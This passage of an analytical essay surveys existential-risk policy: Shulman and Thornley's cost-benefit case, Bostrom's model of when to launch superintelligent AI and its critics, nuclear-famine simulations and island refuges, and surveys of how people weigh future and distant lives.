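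The calculation leaves out nearly all the people the programme would save. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, and fewer than 4 per cent of them are American. Before discounting, the programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, or $80,000 per life saved worldwide. An impartial donor could therefore do more good at first by spending on bednets, which save a life for $4,000, although malaria kills far too few people for all $400 billion to be spent at that rate. The programme looks like a bargain to the American government partly because the government usually pays much more than $2.2 million to save an American life.

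Counting people in other countries would justify further spending. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, that is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. If each country paid according to what its citizens would spend on safety, poor countries would contribute little, but the measure would still protect their people.

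### Why refuges drop out

Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because they think a policy based on the value of all future lives would go too far. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. Voters would not put up with that for long. A policy based on what present citizens are willing to pay would require little of them beyond what is in their own interest.

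Shulman and Thornley also think the ordinary policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point, and so does a monitoring system that halves the second. But once the monitoring system exists, safer research removes only a quarter of a point. This example makes diminishing returns plausible, but it doesn't show how close the two policies would come, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the gap.

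Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent. Someone who counts living people would therefore spend heavily on preventing nuclear war, while someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival might move part of that money to AI and pandemics.

Refuges are the clearest case of something present people have little reason to buy. Shulman and Thornley call them pure longtermist goods, meaning they do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. If an American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe is 1 per cent per decade and a statistical life is worth $11.8 million, a place in a refuge is worth about $118,000 per decade, provided the occupant is already inside when disaster strikes. A self-sufficient underground colony might well cost more than that per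 resident, and everyone outside would pay for it without becoming any safer. The main benefit of a refuge is that a few survivors could rebuild, which would help people who have not yet been born.

Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. This has precedents. The US Justice Department, for example, has cited the willingness of people who don't use wheelchairs to pay for wheelchair-accessible buildings. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should commit to not pushing governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

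This is a reasonable compromise for a democracy, but it isn't impartial. Future people and foreigners would receive only what Americans living today chose to give them. And because rich people can pay more for their moral convictions as well as for their safety, their concern for the future could count for more than poor people's.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligent AI

Shulman and Thornley count only living people and conclude that governments should be more careful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only living people, but finds that they might gain from a gamble that could kill them all, because the technology that creates the danger might also save their lives.

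Bostrom's earlier estimates of the value of reducing existential risk relied on counting future people, but here he adopts a person-affecting view, which leaves them out. He supposes that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could find treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. Without such AI, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left.

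Let x be the probability that launching the AI kills everyone at once. Launching it now raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the limit is 97.1 per cent. If life also became twice as good, it would be 98.6 per cent.

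The limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom remarks that even these are fairly high levels of risk.

Pure time discounting also makes a large difference, even though it applies here within a person's own life. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Most of the apparent case for an extreme gamble therefore comes from years of life centuries from now.

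### How long to wait

Launching now or never is rarely the real choice, because safety research might lower the risk while people wait. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a constant rate r. Waiting costs lives, since some people die of ordinary causes before the launch. In his model, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 19 per cent. Reaching that level from a risk of 50 per cent takes 9.4 years. Another year of research would then lower the risk of disaster by about two percentage points, which is roughly what the average person would lose by waiting another year. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, people should wait only 3.9 years, by which time the risk would be about 3 per cent. If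 research removed just 1 per cent a year, they should not wait at all, because people would die faster than the launch became safer.

Discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the first of these waits from 9.4 to 11.3 years and the last from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the first wait drops to 6.7 years. Adding a preference for avoiding large gambles with one's own lifespan raises it to 8.4 years.

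One of Bostrom's simplifications, a constant yearly risk of death of 1/40, favours haste. It implies that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but he also states that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so fewer people would die during a short wait than the model implies. With a yearly risk of 0.8 per cent, the same formula puts the launch after nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. The right figure lies between the two, because the people now alive would grow older while they waited.

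Bostrom's more detailed versions allow for faster safety research once the finished system exists and engineers can test it. The best plan is then often to develop the technology quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He also considers a case in which ordinary medicine greatly reduces deaths from ageing in the meantime. It could then make sense for people to wait much longer, at least if they discounted the future only slightly.

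### Who gains from an early launch

An average life expectancy of 40 years combines people who can expect to live for very different lengths of time. If a successful launch adds 20 years to anyone's life, a person with L years left can accept a risk of up to 20/(L + 20) without lowering their own life expectancy.

| Years left without the AI | Highest risk, if success adds 20 years | Highest risk, if success means 1,400 years |
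|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 99.4% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% |

When the benefit is modest, the interests of the older and younger person clearly conflict. At a risk of 50 per cent, the launch would raise the older person's life expectancy from 8 years to 14 but lower the younger person's from 60 to 40.

With a benefit as large as 1,400 years, old and young would both prefer a very risky launch to none, but they would still disagree about when to launch. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. By Bostrom's formula, the person with 8 years left should want to launch immediately, while the person with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. By then the older person would have about a one in five chance of being alive.

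Bostrom extends this to people who are sick, poor or miserable. They have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them can't wait long. People who are young, healthy and comfortable have reason to prefer a later date. He thinks people in poor countries still have reason to prefer an earlier one, even though their populations are younger and young people can usually wait, because they have somewhat fewer years left on average even after adjusting for age.

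Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, so Bostrom concludes that they should usually favour an earlier launch than planners who simply add up everyone's years. In the 50 per cent example, the older person gains 6 years and the younger one loses 20. A planner who simply adds up the years would not launch, but one who gives the older person's years four times the weight would.

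This depends on whether the old are worse off. They are if being badly off means having few years left. But a 75-year-old could also be called better off, having already had more life than a child will perhaps ever get. Bostrom rejects judging by years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic disease at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely for having lived less so far, and suggests looking at the total length of each person's life, which would be the same for both.

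A different view of lifespan would favour delay. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. A 75-year-old would then gain little from extra centuries, though she might still gain from better health. A 25-year-old would risk losing 45 very valuable years to gain many later years of little value. Prioritarian weights would now favour the young, because they have not yet had a full life.

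Bostrom argues that people find this view attractive because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes the technology would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that the nine-hundredth year of life would be worth as much as the thirtieth.

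The argument about the poor is weaker because it assumes that they would get the treatment. Suppose someone with 40 years left has only a one in ten chance of receiving the extra 20. A successful launch would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42, so they should accept a risk of no more than about 5 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for someone sure of treatment. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but sets such questions aside. Yet the prioritarian case for speed depends on them, and a planner making that case honestly would first have to guarantee that poor people got the treatment.

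### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the paper leaves out future people. A ten-year delay would lead to at least 620 million deaths at the present death rate. If 100 billion more people would live after us, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save over a billion lives in expectation. A planner who counted all these lives equally would wait ten years to lower the risk by one point, but a planner who counted only living people would need a reduction of nearly eight points.

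The omission also makes two very different disasters look the same. In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can be read more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill half of humanity would then have the same effect on average life expectancy as a launch with a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody. Yet only the first would be sure to leave survivors, who could have descendants. Bostrom has replied to this kind of comparison that deliberately killing some people may differ morally from allowing technology to develop, and that the killing would produce very unequal outcomes. Both points are fair, but his formula doesn't account for either.

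The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom compares a launch to a risky heart operation rather than to Russian roulette, but a heart patient can decide whether to have the operation. A launch would subject everybody to the risk, including people who had refused it. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doesn't insist on unanimous agreement, since that would amount to a ban.

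A defender of Bostrom's position could answer that a delay also lacks consent, since an 80-year-old who wants the launch will probably die if others decide to wait. But exposing a healthy child to a large risk of death is different from not providing a treatment that doesn't yet exist. A vote would not entirely solve the problem, because a majority could still risk the lives of the people who have the most to lose.

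Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what Bostrom assumes they want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1 per cent and find the question absurd. This is a guess, but people plainly care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom discusses one such concern, for relatives, and thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. A wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because it counts only in favour of caution.

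Several assumptions about the outcome are also open to dispute. In Bostrom's models, death is the worst outcome, but existential risks include permanent oppression, and some people would rather die than live under it for 1,400 years. Nobody knows whether the treatments would work. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligent system might also prevent accidents and infections. He also tests a gain of only 20 years, but only in the simplest model, and his calculations of how long to wait all assume the larger gain.

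Bostrom's main reply is that he never set out to decide the whole question. He says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he is leaving the impersonal view for later work, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a note to an online copy, he adds that this later work "might never get done". He has told critics that he regards the person-affecting view as one possible part of a better view, not as correct all things considered. He has also said that the 97 per cent limit shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable. The paper is still a draft, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an October paper on the pace of AI development, cites it as version 1.0.

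Haggstrom calls the first of these replies a way of avoiding responsibility, because Bostrom chose which half of the analysis to publish first. That seems too harsh as a criticism of Bostrom's method. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, and Bostrom did the same for the impersonal view in his earlier work. The criticism is fairer to make of the paper's conclusion, which states unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate comparison, even though it is a good comparison only if nothing is at stake except the patients' prospects.

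Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm by driving research into secret military projects, requiring oppressive enforcement, or turning into a permanent ban. These are serious reasons to be careful about how governments slow a technology down, and they would also matter to someone who counted future people.

The people who decide may have interests of their own. Using an earlier model, Binder found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) that selfish decision-makers who want to survive should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Bostrom raises the opposite worry, that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have reason to delay the launch by a few more decades while the old and sick continue to die.

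## Simulations of who would be harmed first in a global catastrophe

Simulations can estimate where people would die in a global catastrophe, as well as how many. The most detailed ones model famine after a nuclear war, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on the other side of the world.

### From soot to starvation

In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how much food each country would have after each of six imaginary wars. Five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth and largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies. The team linked several models, using the results of each as input to the next.

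The simulations assume that bombs dropped on cities start firestorms, which lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. A climate model calculates how much the soot dims sunlight, cools the ground and reduces rainfall. In the smallest simulated war, the temperature over cropland falls by up to 1.5°C, and in the largest by up to 14.8°C. The planet was about 5°C colder on average during the last ice age. A crop model then estimates harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model estimates the catch.

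Xia's team converted these results into calories per person, using records of what each country produced and ate in 2010. They worked out how many people each country could feed at 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for an underweight person to keep working. They assumed that everyone else would get nothing and starve by the end of the second year, after people had eaten all the stored food.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by end of year two |
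|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The largest simulated war leaves about four in five of the 6.7 billion people the study covers without food. In every scenario, hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the bombs.

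### Bystanders and importers

Cooling depends more on latitude than on who fought. The next table shows how the food supply changes in the second year if international trade stops. In the last column, people eat half of the grain that farmers normally feed to animals.

| Country | 5 million tonnes | 37 million tonnes | 37 million tonnes, half of feed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −5% | −9% | −5% |
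| Pakistan | −1% | −14% | −12% |
| France | +2% | −26% | +16% |
| United Kingdom | +1% | −57% | −51% |
| United States | −11% | −76% | −60% |
| China | −14% | −78% | −75% |
| Russia | +1% | −90% | −88% |
| North Korea | −18% | −98% | −99% |

In the simulated war between India and Pakistan that produces 37 million tonnes of soot, North Korea loses almost all its food, while India loses less than a tenth. Most of the famine happens in countries that had no part in the war. The combatants still suffer heavily. The bombs kill 127 million people, and the calculation of food losses leaves out wrecked roads and contaminated soil.

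For countries that import much of their food, the end of trade can matter more than the cold. If imports stopped and harvests fell by a tenth, a country that grows 40 per cent of what it eats would have 36 per cent of its usual supply. A self-sufficient country with the same poor harvest would have 90 per cent. Xia's team found that a halt in trade would severely affect African and Middle Eastern countries for this reason.

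Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, examined what would happen if countries kept trading. They took Xia's simulated harvests for the 37-million-tonne war and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. Most countries still lost between 50 and 100 per cent of their food imports. Norway and Mongolia lost up to 100 per cent of their imported wheat. Türkiye lost about 8 million tonnes, and Egypt and Indonesia were also among the countries that lost the most. Australia was the only major wheat exporter left.

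Even these results may be too optimistic, because an exporter short of food would probably feed its own people first. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes and exports half. If the harvest falls by 30 per cent, the model cuts exports from 50 tonnes to 35. But if people at home still eat 50 tonnes, only 20 are left to sell abroad, so exports fall by 60 per cent instead of 30.

The pattern of harm also depends on the kind of disaster. Jehn and colleagues compared the war with a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which would deprive farmers of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. The typical country's wheat yield fell by about as much as after the war, but most countries lost only 25 to 50 per cent of their imports, and the losses were much more even across countries.

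### The assumptions that decide who starves

Trade is the most important of these assumptions. After the 47-million-tonne war, the world would still produce enough food for everyone to survive if people wasted nothing, ate all the crops now fed to livestock and shared food equally worldwide. Without trade, and with less drastic changes in diet and waste, 2.5 billion people would starve.

Stopping trade would cause hunger even in a year of normal harvests. Xia's team calculated that about 95 per cent of people could live on what their own countries produced in 2010, but roughly 350 million could not. That is more than the 255 million who would be left without food by the smallest war if people ate half of the animal feed. Closed borders might therefore do as much harm as the smoke after a small war.

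Diverting animal feed to people helps most in countries that grow a lot of feed. After the smallest war, it would turn an 11 per cent fall in the American food supply into a 71 per cent rise, but India would gain only about three percentage points. After the largest war, it would hardly help either country, because so little feed would be left to divert.

Xia's team also assumed that each country would give a full ration to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. If a country had only 480 kilocalories a day for each person, this would save about a quarter of the population, while equal shares would leave everyone with less than a resting body needs. At 1,500 kilocalories, equal shares would be better. People would lose weight and could do little work, but most might live, whereas full rations for some would leave more than a fifth with nothing. Countries usually follow neither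 rule. In 2020, between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished, mainly because they were poor, although the world had plenty of food.

### Resilient foods and continued trade

*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people the world could feed after a nuclear war that released 150 million tonnes of soot, if governments prepared for it. Most of the researchers work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes such preparations. Their model calculates the best use of the available food month by month for ten years, at 2,100 kilocalories per person per day.

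With no trade and no changes in how people use food, 15 per cent of people could be fed, close to the 19 per cent that Xia's team found under similar assumptions. The researchers then added several measures, including "resilient foods" that depend less on the usual climate. These are cold-tolerant crops planted in the tropics, crops in cheap greenhouses, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas.

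| Measures taken | Share of needs met without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and most edible biofuel crops and animal feed diverted to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade but 40 with it. One reason is that without trade a surplus in one country can't feed anyone in another. Coastal countries, for example, would soon have more seaweed than they could eat, and inland countries would have none.

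At 109 per cent of the minimum requirement, there is just enough food for everybody. If the better-fed half of the world ate 2,500 kilocalories a day, the other half would have about 2,080, slightly less than the minimum. Money would also affect who got the new foods, since poorer regions may not be able to afford factories and greenhouses.

Nigeria has a late growing season and small food stores, so without trade many people there would run short in the first six months, before the new foods arrived in large amounts. A programme that raised the world's food supply in its second year could do little for the people who went hungry first. They would need stored grain, or a promise of early shipments that exporters would keep in an emergency.

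Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case. It assumes that the electricity grid and banks still work and that factories can expand extremely fast. Seaweed farms alone would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what the industry made in 2016. Governments restricted food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022, during much smaller crises, so trade seems unlikely to continue unless countries agree on it in advance.

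Still, the researchers estimate that preparatory research and pilot plants would cost $30 million to $300 million, less than a thousandth of the $400 billion ceiling on Shulman and Thornley's programme. That seems well worth paying, even if the real benefit were a small fraction of the model's estimate.

### Exposure, vulnerability and capacity to respond

Climate researchers have long studied why the same hazard hurts some people more than others. A farmer whose land floods is exposed to the hazard. She is vulnerable if she has no savings or other income. Her country has the capacity to respond if it can send food and rebuild the dykes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that, over the previous decade, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

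In a nuclear famine, the countries that cool the most may not be the ones least able to cope. Warming does some of its worst damage in hot, poor countries, whereas a nuclear winter would cool the rich countries of the north most severely. Yet those countries may also have the most to fall back on. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how the United States might make food without growing any crops outdoors, and suggests that the country's large reserves would buy time while its varied industry might keep running without imports. Egypt would have milder weather, but this might do little to protect it from hunger because it depends heavily on foreign wheat.

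These causes also call for different remedies. Preventing the war would protect everyone from the smoke. Grain reserves and trade agreements would help importers, and money and machinery would help countries that can't build their own food factories. A planner who spent everything on protecting the places with the largest temperature drops could leave out many of the hungriest people.

### The islands that might feed themselves

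Some researchers have looked for places that could survive the worst years and help civilisation recover. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, began with disease because an island can close its borders. In a later update, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Australia scored highest on an index from 0 to 1 (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58).

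Boyd and Wilson looked for islands that could produce enough food under severe nuclear winter conditions, then compared their other strengths and weaknesses. They picked out Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia also does well in Xia's results, with wheat supplying almost half the calories once trade stops. In the model, Australian wheat grows well or suffers only small losses because cooler weather suits it.

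About 34 million people live in these five countries, or 0.4 per cent of humanity, and about four in five of them are Australian. If only these islands survived, humanity would continue, but nearly everyone in Africa and mainland Asia might have died. Preparing the islands still makes sense, because letting their people starve too would help nobody, but the islands' survival is a poor reason to spend less on feeding everyone else. Boyd and Wilson left open how islanders would feel about serving as humanity's refuge. Another question is who else the islands should admit.

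Food alone might not save the islands. New Zealand depends on imported fuel and spare parts, and Boyd said in 2023 that he knew of no national plan for such a disaster and did not know whether anyone had considered who should come first in rationing. Distance from the war wouldn't give complete protection either. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) reports on a simulation of a war on the Russian–Ukrainian border in which about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material fell in the Southern Hemisphere.

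### Disputed soot and missing politics

All the famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree sharply about that. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's death tolls with work by Jon Reisner and colleagues, who expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. If only 16 million of the 37 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, the number of people without food would fall from 2.1 billion to about 930 million. Northern crops would also suffer less, so a larger share of the hunger would come from halted trade and fall on countries that import food.

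The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the evidence at Congress's request but did not settle the dispute. The committee found large gaps in what scientists know about the fuel in cities, how fires spread through rubble and how high the smoke would rise. It also found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the bombs to the harvest. The committee thought a state was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The report's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest war.

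In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes a disagreement between university scientists, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories, who mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgement. That may be true, but their figures could still be right, and better measurements would be more useful than guesses about motives. *COMBUST* (2025) helps by mapping the combustible material in American buildings. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

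Newer simulations often take the disputed quantities as inputs. The study of a war on the Russian–Ukrainian border assumes 5 million tonnes of soot, so it doesn't test whether such a war would produce that much. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses earlier runs with 5 and 150 million tonnes to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. That estimate leaves out everyone in countries without nuclear weapons, although damage to the ozone layer would affect them too.

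Better soot estimates wouldn't predict what people would do. Xia's team left out farmers who switch crops and people who flee, though the team expected refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand. According to Jehn and colleagues, the world's wheat trade would effectively end if Australia stopped exporting wheat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited war could bring down water and power systems and overwhelm governments when people needed them most. Two countries with identical harvests could have very different death tolls if one government rationed food fairly and the other fed its soldiers and supporters first.

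## Experiments and surveys on concern for distant and future people

Voters' concern for future people affects whether governments prepare for a nuclear war, and citizens' concern for foreigners would affect whether food-exporting countries kept trading after one. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure both kinds of concern, and small changes in their questions often produce very different answers.

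### Saving lives now or later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. In one version, people chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewer then changed the figure of 200 and asked again. The economists used the answers to estimate how many later lives the median respondent would treat as equal to one life today.

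| Years from now | Later lives equal to one today | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

The rate at which respondents discounted future lives falls as the delay grows. If people applied the rate for a five-year delay over a century, one life today would count as much as about 20 million lives 100 years from now. Respondents disagreed widely. For the 100-year delay, 47 per cent would rather save 100 people today than 7,000 later, while about one in ten chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

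The reasons people gave suggest that much of this apparent pure time discounting had other causes. Among people in the Washington area who always chose to save lives now, 31 per cent expected new technology to save the later people anyway, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. These respondents may have given later lives full weight but doubted that the programme would make a difference. Another 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure discounting.

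Selfishness doesn't seem to explain the answers either. In the national survey, 40 per cent of respondents said they had thought about how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were not significantly more likely to choose saving lives now. When asked about saving people of different ages, the median respondent treated saving one 20-year-old as equal to saving about seven 60-year-olds, although the younger person has only about three times as many years left. Older respondents gave much the same answers as younger ones.

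In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick put several versions of the question to 401 people, and in many versions the answers showed no preference for the present generation. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one version, in which respondents chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 each in their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Eighty per cent chose the equal split. If the later generations come 25 and 50 years after the first, the equal split is worth only about 126 present lives under the weights in the table, so Cropper's median respondent should have chosen to save the 300.

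To test whether people simply like equal numbers, Graham and her co-authors presented British adults with two sets of policies in face-to-face interviews. Every policy would save 6 million lives in total, but only the first set included a policy that split them equally.

| Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generations | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million, 2 million, 1 million | 13% | 23% |
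| None, 3 million, 3 million | 26% | 22% |
| 2 million, 2 million, 2 million | 54% | Not offered |
| 1 million, 2 million, 3 million | Not offered | 51% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% |

When the equal split was removed as an option, half of the respondents chose a policy that saved the most lives in the last generation. Some may have chosen it as a compromise, since it ranks between the other two in lives saved in their own generation. But that can't explain why more than a fifth chose a policy that would save nobody in their own generation. When the question was about floods instead of deaths, the share who favoured their own generation rose to about 30 per cent. The survey covered nearly 10,000 people from a random sample of households, so it is much stronger evidence about public opinion than most studies in this field.

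The British and American results conflict less than they seem to. Cropper and her co-authors asked about anonymous people at some future date, while Graham's team mentioned children and grandchildren, many of whom were already alive. People can care about their grandchildren's generation without having impartial concern for strangers in the year 2500. Still, the British results show that a planner can't cite public opinion as a simple reason to discount future lives.

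### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people than between that war and extinction. They replaced his wars with an unspecified catastrophe that kills either 80 or 100 per cent of the world's population, because recovery seems more plausible after a loss of 80 per cent than 99. Participants ranked the two catastrophes and no catastrophe from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst which difference was greater, and counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent.

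They put the question to 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students, and gave different groups different versions.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder of long-term effects | 50% | 39% | – |
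| People die, and any survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit correctly predicted what most people would say. The researchers think people focus on the immediate victims, and the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity involve four times as many victims as the deaths of the remaining 20 per cent. The zebra version supports this explanation, because people presumably feel less for individual zebras. The evidence from the infertility version is mixed, because the difference between it and the basic version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

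In the last version, participants were told both that the future would be wonderful and that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe. The basic version didn't mention recovery, although Parfit's conclusion depends on it. Some participants who seemed to neglect the future may instead have doubted that the survivors could rebuild.

The researchers also questioned 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad even without further information. This suggests that the question measures something that matters to people's choices, though the result can't show whether the belief led them to the cause or the other way round.

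People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and his co-authors cautiously suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder. But the correlation is weak evidence for that, and a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version never reached the second question because they didn't give the expected ranking.

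### How highly people rank prevention

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked the simpler question of whether extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. In two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143, between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad, between 7 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Schubert's team had earlier found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad. Coleman's team did not repeat the comparison between catastrophes that kill 80 per cent and 100 per cent of people, so that result still rests on the 2019 experiments.

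Most participants in Coleman's studies thought extinction was a serious possibility. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Nearly two-thirds of the 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But the other American sample, asked to rank eight priorities, put extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

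The first result is probably weak evidence about priorities, because people can easily call something the highest priority when they have nothing to compare it with. The ranking question required people to choose, but they weren't told how much difference society could make to each problem. Someone might rank healthcare first because governments know how to build hospitals, and extinction sixth because nobody has shown them what would reduce it.

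Concern only for people alive today can't fully explain the low ranking, because the median American estimate of extinction risk implies up to 400 million expected deaths among the present population alone. Coleman's team also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China.

The researchers tried to change these judgements in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first said how likely the destruction of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered the median threshold they then set for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But they did not prioritise preventing extinction over healthcare and other issues any more than the other participants did.

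In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Most of them understood the method, but it changed neither their threshold nor their priorities. Their median estimate of the risk did fall, from 12 to 5 per cent, which gave them less reason to put extinction first. Coleman and his co-authors suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed and don't depend much on such calculations. But 15 minutes is a short time to change moral priorities, and the experiment doesn't show what a long public debate might do.

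### One certain death or an uncertain number

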